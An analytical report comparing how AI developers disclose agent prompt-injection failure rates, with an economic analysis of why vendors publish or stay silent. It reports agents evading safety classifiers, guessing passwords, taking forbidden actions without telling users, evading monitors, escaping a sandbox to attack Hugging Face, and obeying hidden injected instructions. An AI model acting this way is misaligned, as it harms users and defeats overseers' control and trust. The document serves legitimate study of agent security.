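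The card's browser results cover the bare model and the model with auto mode, but they leave out a common setup, the model with probes alone. Anthropic states that every copy of Cowork uses the probes, even when auto mode is off. A company that uses Opus 5 in Cowork without auto mode can expect a rate between 0% and 3.7%, and the table doesn't allow a narrower estimate.

Anthropic has been fairly open about results that make a new model look worse. VentureBeat notes that the company disclosed that Opus 4.8 did worse in coding than Opus 4.7. In the July card, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as somewhat less robust in coding than Sonnet 5, an earlier model. It also says Sonnet 5 is its strongest model in the browser without safeguards, with attacks succeeding in 0.93% of attempts. Anthropic had not finished setting up the live bug bounty for Opus 5 and said it would add the results later, so buyers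 who read the card only on release day would miss them.

The same card also reports tests of deliberate misuse. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a set of 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, 10 times each, and the model refused 89% of them, about the same as Opus 4.8. On 112 harmful computer-use tasks, such as collecting information on private individuals, its refusal rate was 94%, compared with 82% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards that its products may have.

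Anthropic reports failures that occurred without an attacker, while its own staff were using the model. Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). A long task can involve many completions, so the share of tasks affected could be higher. An early version guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. A near-final version used a command-line tool to open a website after its instructions had ruled that out, and did not tell the user. These examples are more useful than the percentage to a buyer deciding what to look for in an agent's logs.

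Anthropic also had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card's alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. According to Mythos 5's review, the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports suggested that Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims to the user without checking them. Anthropic published the criticism and plans to test for the problem. Although a review by the developer's own model is hardly independent, this one identified a gap that matters to any company planning to run several agents together.

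### OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed much less in the spring of 2026. Its card for GPT-5.5, published on 23 April, had only one prompt injection result. The model scored 0.963 for robustness against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. Higher scores are better, and GPT-5.4 had scored 0.998. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI did not describe the lower score as a regression. The score can't be compared with Anthropic's 31.5%, which measures the success of people inventing new attacks on a browser, because OpenAI's test used a fixed set of attacks through connectors.

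The apparent decline disappeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, which lists GPT-5.5's connector score as 1.000. According to a general note in the card, figures for older models come from recent versions and may vary slightly from those published before. OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.5 after release or changed the test, but it is unclear from the note which. A buyer who recorded 0.963 in a risk assessment in May would have expected about 4% of known attacks to succeed, while the new score implies that almost none do.

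By July, the scores of OpenAI's newer models on the connector test were too close to distinguish them. Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, scored 1.000, and the cheaper Terra and Luna versions each scored 0.999 or 1.000. Scores were lower and varied more on a second test, which used stronger attacks on search and function-calling. Sol scored 0.910, meaning that roughly one in eleven of these attacks worked against it. Terra scored 0.946 and Luna 0.897, compared with 0.697 for GPT-5.4. The table has no score for GPT-5.5 on this test.

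OpenAI was more direct about unprompted behaviour. It said that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, although the rates remained low.

On 3 August OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to discover new attacks by playing against other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in content succeeded on 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Sol is the flagship model but was the most vulnerable of the three to hidden attacks, so buyers should not assume that a more expensive model resists hijacking better.

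GPT-Red also helped to train the models that it tested, so these low rates are weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods. OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training and says that the model became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks as a result.

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, OpenAI dropped both of the older injection tests, saying that recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to perfect to be informative. That is plainly true of the connector test. On the search and function-calling test, however, the last published score for a flagship model was 0.910, and the card gives no score for Astra, so readers cannot check how close to perfect it came. On the GPT-Red test for indirect injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the share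 that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra on coding, tool use and computer use, and the card includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation firm Apollo Research. Besides the workplace tests described earlier, OpenAI ran several others for unprompted or loosely prompted misbehaviour. In one, an agent assigned a browsing task found a message board with instructions to reveal private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed them.

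OpenAI listed among its main findings that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. This affects buyers because OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use in its products for signs of misaligned behaviour and presents that monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

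OpenAI revised the card repeatedly in September and kept a dated log of the changes. On 9 September it added a warning that finding no failures in a test does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it published results from updated versions of some tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs in the original version of one test and 7.3% in the updated version. Anyone comparing models across two OpenAI documents should first check that the test has not changed.

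On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix on dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra and work through email, Slack and text messages. The 2025 index rarely found this kind of agent-specific disclosure. OpenAI simulated 100 inboxes, each receiving 334 ordinary emails and 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. If each inbox counts as one trial, this result is still consistent with at least one attack succeeding in up to about 3% of such inboxes. In another test, GPT-Red refined a single email in response to the agent's behaviour, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

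OpenAI's human red-teamers found problems in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its instructions to the agent and retested some of the scenarios. It says it is still addressing known vulnerabilities, and that exploiting them typically required a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. It gives no success rate for the human attackers, so a buyer who reads only the numbers would see two zeros and could miss that some attacks had succeeded.

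The appendix also shows an agent becoming less reliable as its work accumulates. OpenAI gave dots a first task, a series of related tasks, and then a final one, often changing the agent's permissions without telling it directly. Dots committed a moderate breach, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches. The result is particularly relevant to companies that plan to leave an agent running for weeks, and few other disclosures include anything similar.

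Astra's results do not apply to other models with GPT-6 in their names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published on 7 October, has its own section on prompt injection. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. If OpenAI used the same test as for Astra, attacks succeed against Sol about 14 times as often as against Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A buyer who is offered an agent on GPT-6.2 should start with that card and treat the September figures as out of date.

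### Google and Meta

When VentureBeat made its comparison, Google's published material for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. The model card listed prompt injection under mitigations. A separate report under Google's safety framework covered red-teaming only for the dangerous capabilities listed in that framework, which did not include prompt injection. Google had already published a card for one earlier agentic model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

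Researchers outside Google have published test results for its models. Dziemian and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in their public competition, and Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes Gemini 3.1 Pro in a comparison on a shared Gray Swan benchmark. Both give buyers some information, but neither measures how a Google product performs with Google's safeguards in place across the surfaces where it would run.

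Meta published results for LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails that a company can put around an agent. It includes a classifier called PromptGuard 2 and an auditing tool called AlignmentCheck. Together, the two cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks. This result is useful to a company that builds its own agent and can install the same guardrails, but it is weak evidence of how secure any finished Meta product is. AgentDojo is also public, so people who design guardrails can study it in advance.

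VentureBeat's comparison covers Gemini 3 and Meta's Llama models, so it doesn't show what either company discloses about later models. Anthropic published a result for Meta's newer Muse Spark on the shared Gray Swan benchmark. That is better than no test result, but Anthropic is a competitor and chose which results to publish.

### Vendors that build on other companies' models

Many enterprises will buy an agent from a business software company such as Microsoft, Salesforce or ServiceNow, and these companies publish less about their agents. Of the three, Staufer and colleagues place only Microsoft with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies with the most consistent and extensive safety reporting. But Microsoft's Copilot Studio is not one of the four agents with their own system cards or the three with documented third-party tests. Buyers can't learn from Microsoft's general standard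 for responsible AI how often someone could hijack an agent built in Copilot Studio.

Salesforce's Agentforce is typical of platforms on which customers build their own agents. The vendor offers optional guardrails and publishes little about built-in protections. Seven of the 13 enterprise products in the index had documentation on setting up guardrails but none on sandboxing. How well these agents resist attack therefore depends partly on the customer's choices, and a vendor could reasonably argue that no single failure rate would describe them all. It could still publish the rate for a default configuration, which many customers will leave unchanged.

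The missing tests matter more because at least six of the enterprise platforms let agents carry out tasks with nobody involved. A person designs the agent step by step, but it can then act on a trigger such as a new email. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent once it had started in HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate or n8n.

Buyers can find evidence of past failures. Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or security concerns for Copilot Studio and for ServiceNow's AI agents. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data through indirect prompt injection without the user doing anything. An incident proves that an attack worked at least once, and the vendor's response shows how it handles such problems. But incident counts are a poor way to rank vendors, because a product with no known incidents may have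 had fewer people looking for flaws.

A buyer can sometimes use the model developer's card instead. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different providers, and a customer who picks Opus 5 can look up how the bare model performed in coding or in a browser. That card has the limits described earlier, because the developer tested neither the vendor's setup nor its safeguards. For most enterprise agents in the index, the model's card was the closest thing to a published failure rate.

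### The disclosures compared

The table lists the main disclosures by date and covers prompt injection unless otherwise noted. The entries for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and LlamaFirewall are based on VentureBeat's comparison.

| Disclosure | Surfaces | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards on and off | Outside testers | Regressions admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 | No figures | None described | None | No figures | None found | None; claims improvement |
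| Meta, LlamaFirewall | Agent tasks in AgentDojo | Public benchmark | One rate | Both: 17.6% off, 1.75% on | None found | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Connectors | Known attacks | One score | One score only | No injection bounty | Lower score printed, not called a regression |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Shade; professional red-teamers | 10 per browser scenario; up to 200 in coding and computer use | Both | Gray Swan; one-week bounty | Yes, in coding |
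| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July 2026, extended in August) | Connectors, search, function-calling, simulated agent tasks | Known attacks; GPT-Red | Average per attempt | One set of figures | None named for injection | Yes, more actions beyond the user's intent |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 (July 2026) | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Shade; professional red-teamers | 10 per browser scenario; 200 in coding and computer use | Both, but no browser rate for probes alone | Gray Swan; bounty still to come | None against Opus 4.8; weaker than Sonnet 5 in coding and browser |
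| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and dots (September 2026) | Coding, tool use, computer use, email | GPT-Red; Gray Swan's attacks; human red-teamers for dots | Average per attempt; up to 15 in Gray Swan's test | On in Gray Swan's test; workplace tests with and without the confirmation policy | Gray Swan; UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research for alignment | Yes, harder to monitor |

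## Why developers publish or withhold failure rates

In the spring of 2026, a buyer looking only for bad failure rates would have found Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser and no figure from Google for Gemini 3. Economists have studied markets like this since 1970. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, buyers should treat silence as bad news, so nearly every seller should publish. The agent market doesn't meet those conditions, so most agent vendors don't publish their failure rates.

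### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

The owner of a used car knows how well it runs, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this can destroy the market. In his example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so both sides could gain from every sale. But at a price of *p*, owners offer only the cars whose quality is below *p*. The average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth ¾*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners withdraw the better cars as it falls.

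An agent vendor that spends money on resisting hidden instructions cannot charge more if buyers cannot tell its agent from a careless rival's. Akerlof notes that when buyers judge by a market average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, so each seller has a reason to sell something worse.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review, describe brand and experience as perhaps the most common ways for buyers to judge quality. Neither helps much in judging how vulnerable an agent is to hijacking. A buyer will soon notice that an agent writes clumsy emails, but may never learn that it followed instructions hidden in white text, especially if the attack also made it conceal what it had done.

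### Why silence should count as bad news

Akerlof's sellers had no way to prove that a car was good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered sellers who can prove what they say and cannot lie. One of them sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. If he says a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what he has told them, so his best policy is to tell them everything. This holds even if he has no competitors.

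*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any of his data on a product but cannot misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when data is missing, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

Suppose four vendors sell similar browser agents with failure rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%, all measured by the same test. Each vendor knows its own rate, while buyers know the four rates but not which vendor has which. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 11.5%, for every vendor. The vendors at 1%, 5% and 10% can all look better than that by publishing. Once they do, buyers know that the remaining vendor's rate is 30%, so it no longer gains anything by staying silent.

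The vendor at 10% might hesitate to publish, since 10% is barely better than 11.5%. But if the two better vendors publish, buyers will assume 20% for each of the remaining two, which gives the 10% vendor a strong reason to publish. Economists call this process "unraveling". If it worked reliably, a law against lying would be enough, and a law requiring vendors to publish would be unnecessary.

### Why unraveling stalls in the agent market

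Dranove and Jin list eight conditions for the basic result, several of them strong, and point out that many real markets do not meet them. Four problems matter most for agents: buyers may not notice when a vendor publishes no failure rates, may be unable to compare published rates, may be unable to check them, and may not know whether a vendor that publishes none has run any tests.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which some players had private information and chose whether to reveal it to others. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. The players who withheld information had predicted, accurately on average, how the others would react. Enterprise buyers get little such feedback, because they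 choose an agent perhaps once a year and some hijacks go unnoticed.

When buyers are inattentive, even a small loss of business from publishing can be enough to keep a vendor silent. Suppose publishing loses a vendor as much business as appearing two percentage points worse. If buyers keep assuming a failure rate of 11.5% for any vendor that doesn't publish, the vendor at 10% gains only 1.5 points by publishing, so it stays silent. Attentive buyers would raise their estimate to 20% after the two better vendors had published. The vendor at 10% would then gain 10 points by publishing, so it would publish unless the loss was equivalent to more than 10 points.

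The four vendors in the example also used the same test, which real developers seldom do. VentureBeat found no industry standard for measuring prompt injection, and each developer it compared had devised its own measure. Even a single test can produce very different figures, such as Opus 5's coding results of 0.56% per attempt and 32.5% per scenario. A vendor with those results could honestly present itself as either the best or the worst of the four.

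Rates that can't be compared also make omissions harder to spot. Milgrom's model requires the buyer to be able to detect that the salesman is withholding something. An experienced buyer will notice that a browser agent's result is missing, but a buyer who doesn't know that developers can test browser and coding agents separately won't. The pressure on a vendor to disclose therefore depends partly on how much its customers know about testing.

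Checking a published rate is harder still. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A failure rate is as precise as a weight, but a buyer can't check it without the scenarios and the attacker that the developer used. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely lets outsiders tell exactly how a developer ran a test, whether the conclusions apply more widely, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. If the vendor with a 30% failure rate can publish "5%" without being caught, published rates stop being informative, and buyers again can't tell good products from bad ones, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

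Grossman's partial solution for qualities that nobody can easily check is a warranty against a breakdown that the buyer can see, which would be expensive for a seller of unreliable cars. An agent vendor could likewise promise compensation for a hijacking, though the buyer would have to notice the hijacking and prove it.

The most serious problem may be that some silent vendors have nothing to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings. One of his answers is that shareholders can't be sure the manager has any information, so they can't distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

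To see the effect on the example, suppose there are eight vendors, two at each failure rate, and that one of each pair has never tested its agent. The tested vendors at 1%, 5% and 10% publish. That leaves five silent vendors: four that have not tested, whose rates average 11.5%, and one that tested and found 30%. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so the best estimate for any of them is

(4 × 11.5% + 30%) / 5 = 15.2%.

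The vendor that found a 30% failure rate now has no reason to publish it, because without publication even buyers who reason perfectly will estimate the rate at about half that.

This fits the agent market well, because most companies in the 2025 index published no internal safety results for their agents, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them withheld results. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat an agent as untested on any surface for which the vendor has published no rate. That is more sensible than assuming the agent is safe, but it is generous to a vendor that ran the test and withheld a bad result. A buyer can make such a result harder to hide by asking the vendor directly whether it has tested.

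### Commercial pressures

The clearest commercial reason to publish is that a large customer may insist on it. Brundage and colleagues want governments' purchasing rules to require independent audits of AI developers, and a private company can make similar demands. So far, such demands don't seem to have much affected what vendors publish. Enterprise agents had more blank safety entries than chat agents in the 2025 index, although business customers have more bargaining power than consumers. Some enterprise vendors may share results privately under confidentiality agreements, which the index would not have recorded.

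A good result can also make up for a weak brand. Dranove and Jin repeat the conventional view that strong reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in the US in the 1970s. A little-known agent vendor with a secure product should likewise be especially keen to publish, yet the fullest disclosures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have strong brands. Cost is a likely reason. The prizes alone cost $40,000 in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, and a vendor has to repeat its tests whenever the model changes. A large developer can spread that expense over all the model's customers, while a small vendor's product may have only a few dozen.

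Developers that publish bad results can later get credit for improving on them. Anthropic's 3.70% failure rate for Opus 5 in the browser is more impressive because the 31.5% for its predecessor is public. But publishing also makes later declines visible. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work suggesting that a seller with an unusually good result may hesitate to publish it because it might have to publish a worse one next time. Outsiders could see that GPT-5.5 scored lower on connectors at release than GPT-5.4 only because OpenAI had published the earlier score.

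*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) offers a less flattering account of why developers talk about red-teaming. Tests can find some of a model's weaknesses but cannot guarantee that none remain, and the paper argues that companies use testing to make their safety claims acceptable and to support commercial development. It draws on the study of how institutions manage public fear, and it doesn't measure whether red-teaming reassures anyone. Still, it is a useful warning to buyers who are impressed by a long system card. The argument applies best to general descriptions of how much testing a company has done, and less well to a published 31.5% failure rate, which a company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to disclose.

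Publishing may also help a company recruit researchers who care about safety, since they can see what it does about it. This effect would be hard to separate from everything else that attracts researchers to a leading developer. Regulators may also view a company more favorably if it publishes before anyone requires it to.

The most obvious reason to withhold a failure rate is bad press. VentureBeat defended Anthropic's decision to publish but still opened its article with the 31.5% figure, and many readers will remember only the number. Publishing may also hurt other companies. Dranove and Jin mention a theory that every cigarette maker was reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because disclosure could have reduced demand for all of them. Similarly, a buyer who learns from Anthropic that hidden text can hijack a leading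 browser agent may decide not to buy any browser agent, including a safer one.

A company may withhold a high failure rate because rivals can use it in their sales pitches. Withholding gives only partial protection, because a rival can publish test results for the company's models, as Anthropic did for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that expects this may prefer to publish first, with results from tests run with its own safeguards switched on. But when only a few companies compete, they may all prefer to withhold their rates. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which two competing sellers stay silent even though disclosure is free, because a clear comparison would make them compete harder on price.

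Developers also worry about helping attackers. A bare percentage is of little use to an attacker, so this worry is a better reason to withhold the details of an attack than the failure rate.

No source described here measures how publishing an agent's failure rate affects sales or share prices. The car industry offers suggestive cases of reviews affecting a product's success. The Chevrolet Corvair, for example, suffered after Ralph Nader described its safety problems in a book. But those reviews came from outsiders, and buyers may react differently when a company reports its own faults.

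### Lawsuits and statements to investors

The legal risks became more concrete in November 2026. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and that the attack was foreseeable because the company's testing was flawed and lacked proper oversight. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. The suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026). *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta,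 wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags".

Arizona has also sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a list of incidents, including the escape in July and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Its first footnote quotes a definition of "agent" from OpenAI's guide to building agents. The quotation is harmless, but any company lawyer who reads it will see how easily a published document can end up in a complaint.

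These cases are at an early stage and their claims are unproven, but they suggest that publishing a failure rate affects two kinds of legal claim differently. If a plaintiff alleges deception, an accurate rate helps the company because the company told customers that attacks sometimes succeed. A vague promise that an agent is "secure" is much harder to defend. If a plaintiff alleges that the company knowingly released something dangerous, the same rate is evidence of what the company knew.

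Keeping a bad result private gives a vendor only limited protection against the second kind of claim, since plaintiffs in American courts can demand internal documents. A vendor that never runs the test has no result to hand over. Dranove and Jin describe the same incentive in medicine, where a drug company might do fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose everything it found. A rule that required agent vendors to publish test results, but not to run tests, could therefore leave buyers with less information. Vendors who avoid testing also take a risk, because a court may ask why they sold an agent without checking it.

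Lawsuits over deceptive claims can also make disclosure more useful. Grossman's argument depends on sellers being unable to lie. If vendors expect to pay damages for falsely reporting a 5% failure rate, buyers have more reason to believe a vendor that reports one.

Companies that sell shares to the public face a similar choice about what to tell investors. In its October 2026 share-offering filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Companies write such sections partly to protect themselves against later complaints that they hid a danger, so they have good reason to mention every risk.

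A long filing can still lack candour. After reading the filing closely, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was downplaying the danger to sound like a normal company. He says that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and that much of the text is repetitive. Fear of lawsuits may well lead developers to publish more general warnings of this kind, but buyers can't use them to compare two agents, because attacks may succeed against every agent on the market.

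### What disclosure changed in other industries

Restaurants and hospitals behave much like agent vendors when disclosure is voluntary. Restaurants have usually kept their hygiene reports to themselves until regulators made them disclose, according to Dranove and Jin, who cite a newspaper report from Napa, California. They also observe that hospitals with high rankings often advertise them while average hospitals say nothing. If patients assumed the worst about hospitals that say nothing, as Grossman expected, the average hospitals would advertise too. But most patients don't know that hospital report cards exist, and some may believe that their hospital is above average. Newspaper coverage seems to make more people aware of the scores, so articles that compare agent vendors may be helping buyers more than system cards could alone.

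Compulsory disclosure has its own problems. New York and Pennsylvania introduced report cards for hospitals and doctors in the early 1990s. A hospital can lower its death rate by treating patients better or by avoiding the sickest ones, and Dranove and colleagues argued in a 2003 study that report cards encouraged the latter. Critics also questioned whether the scores distinguished good care from having healthier patients.

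Agent developers may be similarly tempted to choose easier scenarios, or to train an agent to abandon a task at the first sign of trouble, which lowers its attack success rate but makes it less useful. Buyers can guard against this by looking for the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed in the same test. Counting only the injections the model viewed, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, also helps.

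A subtler problem with a single average is that an agent developer could reduce it by fixing the attacks that appear most often in the test, while leaving a rare one that empties a customer database. Similarly, health plans scored on average patient satisfaction may improve preventive care, which affects nearly everyone, and neglect cancer care, which is expensive and affects few. Researchers have proposed giving more weight to groups that count for little in an average. For agents, that would mean weighting each attack by the damage it does, or just publishing a separate rate for the worst ones.

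Developers may also focus on the results they are required to publish. Dranove and Jin describe a theoretical result in which firms invest in the qualities they must disclose and cut back on others. If buyers judged agents only by their resistance to prompt injection, developers would have less reason to prevent agents from deleting the wrong folder when no attacker is involved.

Car safety is a more encouraging case. A law passed in 2000 required disclosure of vehicles' rollover risk, and Dranove and Jin credit it with helping to bring about minimum rollover standards in 2005. They do not say how much it changed what people bought. This suggests published failure rates could be worthwhile even if few buyers read them, because regulators need to know what is achievable before they can set a minimum.

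Outside testers can check a vendor's figures, but they have incentives too. Bond issuers, for example, choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, so an agency that wants more business has a reason to be generous. Vendors can also bias the public record without anyone inflating a score. Suppose a vendor hires three honest red-teaming firms, which measure failure rates of 4%, 6% and 8%, and publishes only the 4%. The published rate is then too low. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement that would stop AI developers from shopping for favourable auditors.

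In some American states, private garages inspect cars for excess emissions, and an inspector known for easy passes can attract more customers. Many local motor vehicle departments respond by testing the inspectors anonymously. A large buyer could test a red-teaming firm in a similar way by giving it an agent with a known weakness and checking whether the firm reports it.

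## Choosing what to publish and what to hold back

A developer that publishes red-teaming results must decide how much detail to give. It could publish a single percentage, or add the rate for each surface, the test method, examples of failures, the attacks that worked and how its defences work. Buyers can use almost all of this. Attackers mainly want the successful attacks and the details of the defences, so the case for withholding those is much stronger than for withholding the rest.

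### Six layers of detail

An overall failure rate is a useful starting point for buyers and is of almost no use to attackers. The main risk is that it could mislead buyers, because the developer chooses which rate to call the overall one. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had a 0.21% success rate against GPT-6 Astra. It also published the result of a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 curated attacks, on which the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, about 40 times as high. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol also looks smaller on that benchmark, where the rate fell to about a third of Sol's 27.0%, than in the GPT-Red test, where it fell to about an eighteenth.

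Readers can't learn much from a large number of tests unless they know what the tests covered. In a letter to Anthropic about three security incidents, the office of US Representative Greg Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 runs covered.

Attack success rates for each surface help buyers much more than a single combined rate, because a company that wants a coding agent can ignore the browser figure. They also help attackers, who will try the browser first if they read Anthropic's figures for an unprotected Opus 4.8. But an attacker can find that out with an afternoon of trial and error, while most buyers would need to build their own test, so publishing the rates helps buyers more than attackers.

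A description of the test method lets buyers compare results and lets researchers find mistakes. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Developers have good reason to withhold the test scenarios, because anyone who has them can train a model on them, but that reason does not extend to the test design. A developer can state how many scenarios it used, how many attempts the attacker had and what counted as success, and can publish a few retired scenarios as samples, without compromising the next test.

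Examples of failures help the people who will supervise the agent. Anthropic's account of an early version of Opus 5 guessing passwords, for instance, suggests that a security team should watch for repeated failed logins. But examples can also embarrass the developer, expose a customer's data or show attackers how to cause the same failure. The developer can avoid most of these problems by using cases from its own tests and describing what the agent did, without including the text that caused it.

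Developers should normally keep the text of a working attack from the public. With ordinary software, a vendor can publish the details once a patch has fixed the flaw. Retraining a model only makes a particular attack less likely to work, and a reworded version may still succeed, so it often never becomes clearly safe to publish. Other developers do need to see the attack, because it may also work on their products.

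Fixed limits and classifiers need different levels of disclosure. A buyer should know about every fixed limit, such as a rule that the agent can email only approved addresses, because the buyer may have to configure it and an attacker gains little from knowing that it exists. This reasoning does not extend to the list of approved addresses. A classifier that scans for attacks is easier to evade if the attacker knows what it looks for, so the developer can disclose that it exists, whether it is on by default and how much it lowers the failure rate, but keep its training data and thresholds private.

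### Who should see the rest

Some people argue that developers should publish everything except working attacks, mostly out of fairness to small buyers. A bank can refuse to sign until a vendor shows its test results, but a firm with 40 employees has to rely on what is public. So do independent researchers, who are the people most likely to notice a badly designed test. Opponents usually reply that some of the material is legitimately secret, and that outsiders still couldn't check whether the developer had reported the results honestly.

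Many vendors prefer to give details only to regulators or to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. In private, a vendor can be franker and show a customer which scenarios failed in the setup the customer plans to use, which would be imprudent to post online. But these customers can't compare what they were shown, so nobody will notice if a vendor shows each of them a different favourable test. Regulators can compare vendors, though they may be forbidden to tell buyers what they found. Confidential sharing therefore works well only when vendors also publish their rates.

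Brundage and colleagues propose a third arrangement, in which independent auditors see non-public material and publish a conclusion. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 gives auditors more access and covers the company as a whole. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. A buyer who is told that a developer "has been audited" should ask how much the auditor had to take on trust.

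METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* illustrates what access to unpublished material can add to a review. For its earlier review of the same Anthropic report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence readers can't see. This is a good habit for any auditor, because readers then know how much of the argument they can check for themselves.

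Audits are slow and broad, which limits their use to someone buying an agent. A favourable judgement on a developer's safety practices wouldn't show how often the buyer's email assistant will follow a supplier's hidden instructions. Audit conclusions also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Developers could already do the same for published failure rates with almost no extra work.

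Some critics see red-teaming reports as security theatre (measures that reassure people without protecting them) or as safetywashing (the use of safety work to improve a company's image). Spelda and Stritecky give two arguments for this view. The first is that even simple software has too many possible paths for anyone to test them all, so an estimate of its reliability depends on assumptions about the untested ones, and language models are no easier to test. The second is that red-teaming isn't well defined, so almost any procedure that might uncover harmful capabilities can be called red-teaming.

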